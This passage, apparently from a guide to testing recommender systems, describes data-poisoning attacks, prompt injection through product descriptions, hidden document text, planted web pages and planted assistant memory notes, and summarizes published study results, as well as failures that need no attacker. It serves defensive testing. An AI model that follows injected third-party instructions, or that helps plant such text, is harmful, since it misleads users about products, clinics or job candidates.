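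But a more exact calculation does not always make the attack stronger. The full calculation did worse than a partial one on the synthetic data when a neural network replaced matrix factorisation. On real data, the version that used only the direct effect mostly did as well as the one that needed more computation. A vendor who cites an old experiment as proof of robustness should be asked how the attack handled retraining, but a tester need not assume that the method needing the most computation is the strongest.

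Attackers have other ways to avoid repeated training. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes single-level methods, which hold the model's parameters fixed while adjusting the fake data. As a compromise, attackers can use the slope and curvature of the training loss to approximate how a trained model would change if one record counted slightly more, without retraining it. Minghong Fang and co-authors based a 2020 attack on these influence estimates. The approximation works best when each record changes the model only slightly, so it is least reliable where data is sparse.

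### Attacking a stand-in

An outsider rarely has the operator's model. He can train a surrogate, a model of his own that he hopes is similar, then compute profiles that work on the surrogate and submit them to the real service. The attack depends on transfer, which is whether profiles that work on the surrogate also work on the operator's model.

Fake profiles computed on one model often work against another, so using an unusual model is evidently no protection in itself. Tang and colleagues tested this on Gowalla, a public set of location check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users, or 1%, whose check-ins they had computed on a matrix factorisation model, and counted a hit if any of five target venues reached a user's top fifty. For popular venues, the hit ratio rose from 10.1% to 14.1% when the system under attack also used matrix factorisation. It rose only from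 11.8% to 12.5% in one neural model, but from 15.0% to 25.5% in a neighbour method that compares items, the method least like the model used to compute the attack.

Tang and colleagues describe unpopular venues as harder to promote, which is true in percentage points, since the rise for matrix factorisation was 1.8 points rather than 3.9. But the least popular venues started at 0.05%, so the attack took them from about seven users' lists to about 240. An unknown clinic or lender might well think that reaching about 230 more users is worth creating 131 fake accounts.

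Fake profiles optimised against a surrogate model can lose some of their effect on other models. When Xie and colleagues repeated Tang's attack on MovieLens-1M, it increased the hit ratio at ten by 32% on the surrogate but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. These are relative increases, so a rise from 3% to 4% would count as 33%. They conclude that the profiles fit the surrogate too closely. To correct this, in each round their software first shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then adjusts the profiles to work better against the altered surrogate.

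The extra step made the attack clearly more effective against LightGCN, a model that passes information along the network of users and items. Its HR@20 was 4.2% without an attack, 4.9% with Tang's method and 6.4% with the extra step. Among 6,014 users, the rise from 4.2% to 6.4% means that about 135 more people see one of the five films, using 60 fake accounts. The step added little on the surrogate itself. Xie and colleagues also argue mathematically that their method should transfer, but they assume that the unknown model's parameters are close to the surrogate's, which an attacker cannot check. All five models in their test learn from the same table of clicks. A service that combines retrieval, ranking and hand-written rules might respond differently.

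### Linking the target to something popular

Many shops and video sites show what other people viewed together with the current item. In the simplest version, the software counts shared visits, or co-visitations, and lists the items with the highest counts. Suppose a page for a popular blood-pressure monitor has room for five such products. The fifth has 40 shared visits with the monitor, and the product an attacker wants to promote has 12. If the attacker adds 29 fake visits to both pages, the promoted product reaches 41 and takes fifth place, where everybody who looks at the monitor may see it. The attacker doesn't need to know any user's tastes, only to decide how to divide a limited number of fake visits among popular pages, which is a routine optimisation problem.

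Guolei Yang, Neil Gong and Ying Cai developed the co-visitation attack in 2017 and, according to Mao and colleagues, directed it at YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. Mao and colleagues also mention earlier work by Xing and co-authors, who exploited a browser weakness to add false clicks at YouTube, Google and Amazon. Such a weakness lets a web page make a visitor's browser send clicks to another site where the visitor is logged in, so the false clicks come from a genuine account. Attacks on deployed services are rare in this literature, and these are weak evidence of how the same sites would respond today. In the MovieLens test by Xie and colleagues, the co-visitation attack raised BPR's hit ratio only from 2.94% to 3.05%. But the attack was designed for lists built from counts, and an operator whose site still displays such a list should test that list separately.

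The same idea works against models that learn vectors. IndirectAD, an attack by Mao and colleagues, first searches for a trigger, an item that is easier to promote to the intended audience than the target is. It runs one round of optimisation on each candidate and picks the one that responds most. It then computes profiles that promote the trigger and also contain the target, so that the trained model treats the two as closely related.

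In a test on Amazon book reviews from about 22,000 users, the target book started in nobody's top twenty. Ten fake accounts (0.1%) put it in the top twenty for 1.14% of a group of readers with similar histories, and five accounts did so for 0.38%. All the results for this group are multiples of 0.0952%, which fits a group of 1,050 readers, so the ten accounts apparently reached twelve people and the five accounts reached four. When the audience was a random third of all users, with no shared taste for a trigger to exploit, ten accounts put the book in the top twenty for 0.40%.

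Mao and colleagues present this as a large improvement because Tang's attack scored zero in the same comparison. But Tang's attack scored 0.31% in their detection experiment, which also used Amazon books, 0.1% fake users and a random audience. Their results on MovieLens-1M, with three fake users and then one, are even less reliable. The hit ratio of the same model without an attack differs by up to 0.63 percentage points between the two sets of results, which is larger than five of the six gains they report. The experiment provides fair evidence that linking the target to a trigger helps, at least on Amazon books, but it doesn't establish that a single account can manipulate a film recommender.

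The largest effects by far come from generative recommenders, which represent each item by a short code and write the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model writes words. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained such a recommender on three public datasets with added fake histories, in which a popular trigger item comes directly before the target item. It measured how often the target reached the top ten for real histories that end in the trigger.

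With 1% fake histories on Amazon's industrial products, random items followed by the target increased this rate by 0.1 percentage points. Inserting the trigger just before the target increased it by 43.3 points. When the researchers also used the recommender's answers to choose the items before the trigger, the increase grew to 52.4 points. Choosing these items mattered more with only 0.5% fake histories, where it took the increase from 19.9 to 36.7 points. On office products with 1%, it added almost nothing (33.5 against 33.9 points). Most of the increase therefore came from placing the trigger just before the target, which requires no optimisation.

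In one of their examples, the history consists of cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper, which is the trigger. Before the attack, a certain metal clamp was not among the fifty recommendations the researchers saved, but afterwards it ranked first.

An operator who monitors only average accuracy could miss an attack that determines what the customers of one product see next. Accuracy on histories that didn't end in a trigger hardly changed for the two sets of Amazon products and fell slightly for a set of short videos. Tang and colleagues had also found that the attack barely affected overall accuracy on their synthetic data.

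### Reading the effect sizes

The strongest results are hard to compare, because each study counts hits differently.

| Experiment | Data | Fakes | What counts as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Check-ins, matrix factorisation | 1% (131 accounts) | Any of five popular venues in the top 50 | 10.1% to 14.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | Film ratings, LightGCN | 1% (60 accounts) | Any of five films in the top 20 | 4.2% to 6.4% |
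| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books, matrix factorisation | 0.1% (10 accounts) | The target in the top 20, among similar readers | 0% to 1.14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Amazon industrial products, generative model | 0.5% of histories | The target in the top 10, after the trigger item | Up 36.7 points |

Generative recommenders appear many times more vulnerable than the others in the last column in large part because their result covers only histories that end in the trigger, though some of the difference may be real. If one history in a hundred ended in the trigger, an increase of 36.7 points for those histories would be less than 0.4 points across all users. The table also has no results for the trigger method on the older models, measured in the same way.

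The right denominator depends on the harm. A platform concerned with its general quality can average over all users, but a hospital concerned with patients who have one diagnosis needs the conditional figure for those patients. If a drug reaches the top of the list for a third more of the patients who have just had a certain test, that matters even if the average patient sees no change.

### What the experiments leave out

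Most of these studies assume an attacker who knows a great deal. Xie and colleagues give theirs all the real users' data. Mao and colleagues give theirs only half of the data to compute the fake profiles, which they then test on a model trained on all of it. *Spattack* (2025) argues that access to complete or nearly complete interaction data is often unrealistic, because such data is typically sparse, scattered or private. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that Amazon's reviews and Twitter's follower lists are open to anyone. Both points are valid, but for different systems. Nobody publishes the click histories of jobseekers or patients, so an outsider would have less data to work with in hiring or health than in retail, though an insider or a vendor may have all of it.

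Keeping the data secret would not stop the attack on generative recommenders. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees no real histories or model parameters, and can only submit invented histories and read the recommendations. On the set of short videos, 100 such queries produced nearly the full effect (22.5 points rather than 23.2). A public website normally recommends from an account's actual history, so each query might require some clicks to build that history. Querying is much easier on a service that lets developers submit any history.

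Experimenters also write fake profiles straight into the training data, while a real attacker has to register accounts, keep them active and evade the platform's detection, and may fail at any of these steps. Mao and colleagues list these obstacles and warn that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. They note that on a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. At the earlier example's invented price of $20 per review, these would cost $200,000 and $10,000. On a specialist job board with 2,000 users, 1% is 20 accounts, which would cost $400.

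This arithmetic holds only if the attacker needs a fixed share of all users, which the experiments don't establish. Their datasets are all fairly small, and none of the studies tests how the number of fake profiles needed grows with the size of the platform. Alexandra Souly and co-authors reported in 2025 that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is. If recommenders behaved the same way, attacking a large platform would take far fewer fake profiles than the percentages suggest.

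The choice of data may have the opposite effect, leading published results to understate the risk to the very items that a hospital or an employer should worry about. Most of these experiments use film or shopping data, which is already plentiful, and researchers usually make it denser by discarding users and items with few interactions. Tang and colleagues removed users and venues with fewer than 15 check-ins. For one of their datasets, Xie and colleagues kept only users and items with at least ten interactions, and Mao and colleagues required five. Such filters would have removed a new applicant or a rare treatment.

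An operator can correct for some of this with a test on its own data. The tester can use ARLib, a free library of 15 published attacks released with *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). She should keep the records that researchers discard and include some target items with only a handful of interactions. She should also train the clean system several times, because a gain smaller than the difference between two clean runs isn't evidence that the attack worked. Then she can add fake profiles one at a time, starting with simple ones that pair the target with a popular item, until the target reaches the top k for the group that matters. She can multiply the number of fake accounts by their price and compare the total with what a place on that list is worth.

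## Testing a system that reads text: descriptions, web pages and assistant memory

Fake profiles require accounts, and most have no effect until the operator retrains the model. A seller who edits a product description may need neither new accounts nor retraining, because an LLM-based recommender reads text about the items each time it answers. Operators of recommenders that read text therefore need a second set of tests that alter descriptions, documents, web pages and saved notes instead of ratings.

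### Instructions and data in one input

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. In a shopping assistant, the sequence usually starts with the operator's instructions, followed by the user's question, any saved notes about the user, and the product descriptions or web pages that the software has retrieved. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and anything in the sequence can affect each choice. Developers can put markers around third-party text and train the model to evaluate that text without following any instructions in it. This makes the model less likely to obey a command in a product description but can't guarantee that it won't, because the model processes third-party text in the same way as the operator's instructions.

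Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a language model processes so that the model serves that person's aim. The text may contain instructions or only false data, such as an award that a product never won. A filter that looks for commands will miss the invented award, which looks just like a real one.

The damage one injected text can do depends partly on how the operator groups products into requests to the model. If the software sends each product separately and asks for a score, text injected into a description can directly change only that product's score. If it puts twenty products into one prompt and asks for a ranking, the injected text can also affect how the model treats the other nineteen.

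Answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. A tester therefore has to run the original text and the altered text many times under the same conditions and compare them:

effect of the text = share of runs that recommend the item with the altered text − share that recommend it with the original

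Suppose a product appears in 40 of 100 answers with its original description and in 55 of 100 with a new one. The effect of the new description is 15 percentage points, not 55%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty with 100 runs of each version, but about one time in three with 20 runs of each.

### Rewriting an item's own description

The most direct way to manipulate a recommender that reads text is to change the text that the seller already controls. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe textual attacks as subtle, malicious changes to item descriptions, and consider recommenders that rely on text especially vulnerable. Some methods swap words for synonyms or add typing errors, while others use a language model to imitate the descriptions of popular items. Jinghao Zhang and co-authors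 showed in 2024 that such rewriting can promote an item after training has finished.

Most of this research gives the attacker access to the model or to the operator's prompt. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker neither. The attacker sees 20% of the real interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries. GPT-4o first guesses the operator's instructions from what users chose after earlier purchases. The software scores each guess by how well a small surrogate model predicts those choices, combines and varies the best guesses, and stops when the score no longer improves. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the observed histories and on slightly altered ones labelled by querying the real system.

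Next, GPT-4o studies the titles of items that are popular or that the surrogate often recommends, and rewrites the target's title in the same style. In one example, the title of a waterproof eyebrow pencil in soft grey gained the claim that it is long-wearing and a weight of 0.04 ounces. To keep the rewrite close to the original, the software checks how similar the two titles are in meaning and in wording. The second check is

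word overlap = words that appear in both titles ÷ words that appear in either

For beauty products, the overlap should be at least 0.7. The two eyebrow-pencil titles share five of eleven words, or 0.45, so this rewrite is below the limit. If no version passes, the software keeps its best attempt. Neither check tests whether the title is true, so a seller whose pencil wears off within hours could get the same one.

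The attack also needs fake accounts, equal to 2% of all users, and retraining. Zhao and colleagues tried to promote five of the least popular items in each of three public datasets and recorded how often they reached the top fifty:

| Data | Fake accounts | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Extra users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | About 805 | 0.0317% | 0.0927% | About 25 |
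| Goodreads books | About 121 | 0% | 0.0657% | About 4 |
| Steam games | About 598 | 0.0843% | 0.1635% | About 24 |

The account numbers follow from the 2% share, and the last column assumes that the hit ratios cover all users. On beauty products, the top-ten hit ratio almost quadrupled, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, but this would mean that the products reached only about sixteen people instead of four. At this rate, the attack would rarely earn back what its accounts cost.

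Changes to titles alone had small and erratic effects. Typing errors raised the top-ten hit ratio for beauty products to 0.0199%, while synonyms lowered it to 0.0079%. On Goodreads, stray punctuation without any fake accounts did as well as the full attack. The researchers retrained the model on the altered titles even in these comparisons, so the results don't show how an edit would affect the next request without retraining. The tested items were also ones that almost no users would have seen, so an operator's own test should include some that already rank just below the cutoff.

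### Instructions hidden in a document

Software that extracts text from a file often picks up text that a human reader is unlikely to see, such as white letters on a white page, tiny print and comments that the viewer doesn't display. Hidden text doesn't have to sound plausible to a human, so its author can simply tell the model what to conclude. This kind of manipulation matters most where outsiders routinely submit documents, such as résumés in hiring or referral letters in medicine.

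A tester can prepare two copies of a document that are identical except that one contains a hidden request for a harmless, recognisable change to the system's answer. If the change appears, the model has followed an instruction from a third party. If it doesn't, the tester should still compare the two copies' scores, because hidden text can change a score even when the model doesn't carry out the request.

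If the software summarises each document once and reuses the summary, a false claim can remain in the summary after the original document is deleted. The tester should therefore check stored summaries as well as the first answer.

### Pages planted for retrieval

An assistant with web search turns the user's question into queries, retrieves a few pages and adds their text to the model's input. The author of a planted page never has to touch the operator's system, but the page has to succeed twice:

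chance of success = chance that the search returns the page × chance that the page then changes the answer

Both chances are higher for narrow questions. Thousands of pages discuss the best credit card, but perhaps three cover pensions for self-employed divers. A fourth page has a good chance of being retrieved, and there will be little in the other results to contradict it.

A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater just by writing a blog post that said so, as Landymore recounts in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams*. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs.

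These demonstrations are good evidence of cause and effect, because nobody except the experimenter had any reason to write about the invented company. They are much weaker evidence of how often an attack would work. The "up to 100%" figure comes from the most successful condition, and Fractl has a business interest in telling companies that they can influence AI answers.

### Fake and dead shops in chatbot answers

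The cause is harder to establish when a real fraudulent shop appears in an answer. In September 2026 Podqi, a brand-protection company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports 6,795 answers in total, which works out at three from each chatbot for each question about each brand. About 9% of the answers mentioned a website that Podqi classed as risky. The share was 4% for Gemini, 8% for ChatGPT and 15% for Perplexity.

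Podqi examined 4,437 domains and classed 718 as "risky", of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. Someone could later register a dead domain and open a fake shop there, but nobody is earning anything from it now, so its appearance looks more like an error than manipulation. Podqi counted risky sites regardless of how they got into the answers, so even a live fake may have arrived through ordinary search ranking, with no text aimed at a language model.

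The chatbots often presented these sites as safe. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% described it as a place to shop, 34% named it without comment and 9% gave a warning. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers and Perplexity in 2%.

The wording of the question mattered too. Asking for a brand's regional websites produced risky sites in 16% of answers, including answers about roughly forty brands with no local shop. Asking this implies that such a site exists, and a fake site with a country name in its address seems to fit the request. Asking where to buy the brand produced risky sites in only 6% of answers, but just one of those 82 answers contained a warning.

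Podqi chose the questions and brands in advance, and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so 9% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in everyday shopping. Clubic also notes that different AI models classified the websites in the two rounds of the test. Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it has a reason to publicise the problem, but the three chatbot companies could easily point out large errors in its count.

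The companies did not dispute the results in their replies, as reported by Tom's Guide in *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* and by Clubic. Google said that Gemini can make mistakes and that it shows links to its sources so users can check its answers. These links help users check claims about a product, but they are less useful when the link itself leads to the fake shop. OpenAI said it was improving its safeguards so misleading sites are less likely to appear in shopping results, and Perplexity said it had never claimed to be 100% accurate.

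It can be hard to tell an error from an attack. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. ChatGPT then recommended imitation shops to people who asked for the brand's handbags. Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver suggested that malicious content might have poisoned ChatGPT's training data. A simpler explanation is that the imitation shops were the best match left on the web. Landymore reports no evidence that would show which explanation is right.

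Criminals may nevertheless be getting better at exploiting such errors. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a chatbot for the login pages of fifty brands, and about a third of the addresses were wrong, mostly unclaimed or parked domains that the model had made up. Netcraft later ran nearly 3,000 queries on four AI search services, and its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports links to live sites under attackers' control. These links are more dangerous than the invented addresses, which usually lead to empty pages, because users may give their passwords to the attackers.

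### Notes left in an assistant's memory

A planted page affects only answers for which the search returns it, whereas a note in an assistant's memory can affect any later conversation.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to add notes to AI assistants' memory through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The link behind the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is an instruction to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Someone who clicks expects the summary and has no reason to check whether the assistant has saved anything else.

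Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial websites. Some only contained an instruction to treat a site as a source, while the most aggressive ones added a whole advertisement to the assistant's memory. Free software for making the buttons was already available, and its promoters described it as a way to make AI more likely to cite a site.

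These figures count attempts. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note or how often the note changed an answer. Microsoft counted links in email, but the buttons are on websites, so the true number of attempts could be much higher.

The missing figures can make an enormous difference:

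people affected = people who click × share whose assistant saves the note × share who later ask about the subject × share whose answer the note changes

In an invented example, 500 people click and 20% of their assistants save a planted note. If 30% of those people later ask a relevant question and the note changes 10% of the answers, three people get different advice. But the note stays in memory, so it can affect later answers too. If each of those 30 people asks ten relevant questions, and each answer has a separate 10% chance of changing, about 20 of them will get altered advice at least once. Testing with only one question after planting the note would therefore understate the risk.

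A tester can measure each stage with a fresh account. She asks a set of questions, opens the link, checks what the assistant has saved, and then asks the same questions in new conversations. If the assistant saves nothing, the attempt failed at that stage. If it saves the note but its answers stay the same, the operator should still delete the note, because it may have more effect on answers to other questions or on a later model.

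### Recommenders built from agents

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item its own agent, a language model with a memory written in ordinary text. In AgentCF, one such system, a user agent compares two films in each round. It then updates its notes on the user's taste, and the two item agents update the films' descriptions. A false claim about one film can therefore enter a user's notes and later appear in another film's description.

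Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, tested how far such claims spread among 100 users, with 50 to 200 films. They took control of a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents, and planted an obscure concept in them, such as a little-known genre. Another language model then judged whether each remaining agent's memory contained the concept. In the standard version, with 100 films, the concept reached about 32% of the remaining user agents and 63% of the remaining item agents.

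With the same users, the concept reached 48% of the honest item agents when there were 200 films and 77% when there were 50. Letting users compare three films per round instead of one raised the figure for items from 57% to 75%, while the figure for users stayed near 30%. Hu and colleagues suggest that users partly recover because later contacts with honest agents correct the notes. The early pace of spread didn't always predict the final level, so a tester should continue until the rate settles.

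Controlling a quarter of the agents is a generous assumption. In the main version of the attack, the researchers also replaced the instructions of the agents they controlled, which an outside seller normally can't do. Their tests with altered film descriptions are more relevant to sellers, and there planting a false claim worked much better than tampering with the wording. Each time an agent updates its memory, it rewrites the text as a coherent summary, which corrects odd spellings but keeps the false claim. Wrong descriptions also reached users directly and spread from there to other films, whereas false notes in users' profiles did not spread easily to other users.

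These percentages measure how many memories contain the planted concept, not how often an attack changed the recommendations. An agent may rank films exactly as before even with the concept in its memory. The judging model may also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues spot-checked its labels by automatic matching but had no full set of human judgements to compare them with.

### Where marketing ends and an attack begins

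Companies have long adapted their websites to search engines. The equivalent for chatbots is generative engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging web content so that AI answers mention it. Much of this is harmless, and some of it also helps customers, as when a company replaces a vague slogan with a clear list of prices.

The companies in Microsoft's study might defend their buttons as marketing too. They made no attempt to steal anything, and a person who likes a website may want an assistant to remember it. The trouble is that the button promises a summary and does something else. The same distinction, which already separated visible from hidden skills on a résumé, applies to the other routes:

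| Open practice | Similar practice that is an attack | What makes it an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a true feature to a product title | Adding a feature the product lacks | The claim is false |
| Praising a product on the maker's own site | Publishing the same praise as an independent test | The author hides who wrote it |
| Offering a button labelled "remember this site" | Hiding the same request behind a summary button | The user hasn't agreed to it |

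If an assistant's terms forbid third parties from writing to its memory at all, even an honestly labelled button that does so counts as an attack. The rules can also be too vague. For example, a travel site might publish forty nearly identical pages, one for each question a chatbot user might ask, without lying or hiding anything. An operator who objects to such pages should say in advance how it treats them.

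Open practices can still distort a ranking. A lender that can afford to have every page rewritten for chatbots may appear above one that can't, for reasons unrelated to their loans. Banning the practice would be hard to justify when each page is accurate, but the operator could give less weight to what sellers write about themselves and more to facts it has checked.

### Whether newer models resist better

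Many of the models in these tests are old or small. Zhao and colleagues attacked a Llama model with three billion parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial assistants. Netcraft's 2025 test used the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI has since superseded. Techlicious points out that Netcraft didn't say whether it had used a version that could check links on the web. A vendor can reasonably argue that its current model would do better, but it should have to support that claim with its own test results.

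Some evidence supports that objection. Hu and colleagues repeated one attack with several models and found the newer ones harder to manipulate. They attribute this to better safety training and wider knowledge, which give an agent more chances to correct a false claim when it updates its notes. Microsoft also reports that, in several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported memory attacks on its Copilot assistant.

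The choice of product may matter as much as its age. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand and asked chatbots 56 questions about it, some of which assumed events that never happened. ChatGPT, with models up to GPT-5, answered 53 or 54 correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40% and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Perplexity also had the highest share of risky sites in the Podqi test, in September 2026. Both tests found large differences between assistants, though neither measured resistance to deliberate attack.

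Wider knowledge also helps a model detect false descriptions of some subjects more than others. The films in Hu and colleagues' test come from a famous public dataset, so a new model's training data probably included enough about them for it to detect a false description. It would have no such information about an ordinary job applicant or a clinic that opened last month, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for private data. An operator in hiring, health or finance should therefore test with invented people and products, and repeat the test each time the vendor changes the model.

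## Testing for failures that need no attacker

The tests so far cover deliberate attempts to change the ranking. A recommender can pass all of them and still fail people when nobody has tampered with its data, because the data is sparse, wrong or out of date, or because the developers trained the model to predict the wrong thing. Average accuracy often hides these failures, so each needs its own test.

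### Too few records to tell people apart

A candidate usually applies for only a few jobs. *ConFit v3* (2026), a paper on matching résumés to vacancies, points out that this makes the records of who was accepted very sparse and often noisy. When a prediction depends on three neighbours, one honest mistake can move it as far as the fake profile did in the earlier example.

A system with little data about a new user may recommend whatever suits people in general, and such a list can still score well. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) used a simple test for this on software that recommends which proteins a drug might act on. They used published measurements for 79 molecules and 65 proteins, and counted a hit when the molecule suppressed at least 70% of the protein's activity. Five proteins picked at random would include 0.61 hits on average, while the five recommended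 by a system called BALM included 1.33. The researchers then gave each molecule a list made for another molecule, and BALM still averaged 1.33 hits. It had found proteins that many molecules suppress, but its lists were no better for the molecule they were made for than for any other. Another system, Nesso-1, fell from 2.35 hits to 0.89 after the same exchange.

An employer can swap the shortlists for similar vacancies and ask recruiters to grade them without knowing which ones were swapped. If the swapped shortlists get almost the same grades as the originals, the ranker is not using what distinguishes the vacancies. The same test would reveal an investment assistant that does not use what clients tell it about themselves.

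To test how a recommender handles new users, the tester can take people with long histories, hide all but three of each person's records and compare the resulting recommendations with the original ones. She should also report accuracy separately for people with few records, since an average over all users mostly reflects those with many.

### Wrong records and missing ones

Some records are genuine but misleading. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of research on robustness by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), gives accidental clicks and gift purchases as examples. A woman who buys a walking frame for her father may then get recommendations meant for someone with bad hips. In medicine, errors also enter records when staff digitise handwritten notes or software transcribes dictation.

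Getting different results from two versions of the same facts is a warning sign. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) turned each invented candidate's profile into several résumés that differed in wording, layout, polish and the quality of the extracted text. They discarded versions that changed the evidence of competence. When only the presentation changed, Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model in their test, still reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates, and a Mistral model reversed 41.4%. Both are small, older models, but an operator can run the same test on a current one with a few dozen résumés.

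Missing records do more damage when the reason they are missing is linked to the outcome. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each have diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in the first district, but half of those in the second live too far from a clinic, so its records contain only 50 cases. A model trained on these records will associate living in the second district with good health and recommend fewer check-ups there.

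To find the problem, the tester should first check whether the share of people without a test result differs between groups, and then collect some of the missing results. If doctors tested 200 randomly chosen people from the 950 without a diagnosis in the second district, they would find about ten cases, whereas in the first district they would find none. Testing the model's predictions against records withheld from it won't reveal the problem, because those records have the same gap.

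### A target that stands in badly for the goal

A recommender learns to predict whatever its developers record as the right answer, and this target often stands in for something harder to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that selected patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It didn't use race as an input. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

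The researchers obtained scores and health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

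The software nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. This is also a case of selectively missing data, since care that a patient never receives isn't recorded as a cost.

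In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target. The results below are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

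| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three models on its accuracy, yet the choice of target almost doubled the share of Black patients.

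Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (reported P = 0.83). If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. An operator therefore can't count on human reviewers to make up for a bad target, at least when those reviewers start from the software's list.

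The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the work on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to an index of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The replication makes it unlikely that the problem was limited to one hospital. But the number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because it includes only diagnosed conditions and may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

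To test for a bad target, an operator can write down the real goal before looking at what data is available, find a separate measure of that goal, and use it to compare groups of people who have the same score. If one group is consistently sicker or better at the job, the model is predicting something other than the real goal.

### When the population or the conditions change

Suppose a job recommender finds good matches for 80% of experienced applicants and 60% of school leavers. If 90% of applicants are experienced, it succeeds 78% of the time overall. If the site then advertises in schools and half of its applicants are school leavers, the overall rate drops to 70%, even though the model works as well as before for each group. The operator could have predicted this drop from the old results for each group and the new mix of applicants.

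Old results are less useful when the link between the data and the outcome changes. If interest rates rise from 2% to 6%, borrowers with the same profile as those who used to repay may no longer be able to. The operator can learn how many only from new repayment records. Until these arrive, it can at least watch for changes in the inputs, such as average income or the share of applicants from each region.

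A test on randomly chosen records hides changes in the data because it mixes old and new records. The tester should train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones, or train it at one hospital and test it at another. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes retraining the model on newer data and measuring how well it retains past patterns (stability) and how quickly it learns new ones (plasticity). The paper's preliminary results for three types of algorithm on book data suggest a possible trade-off between the two. A clothing shop may want a model that adapts within days, while a hospital may want one that retains what it learned about a rare disease despite a few unusual weeks.

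### Recommendations that create their own evidence

A recommender's output influences which data it gets next. In drug discovery, for example, the pairs that scientists choose for testing determine which new measurements the model can learn from. This feedback loop can turn a small accident into a permanent difference.

Two equally good pain clinics might each help six patients in ten but, by chance, get different early results, with three good reports from the first clinic's first five patients and two from the second's. If a recommender then sends everyone to the clinic with more good reports, at a rate of 100 patients a month, the first clinic will have about 63 good reports after one month and about 603 after ten, while the second will still have two.

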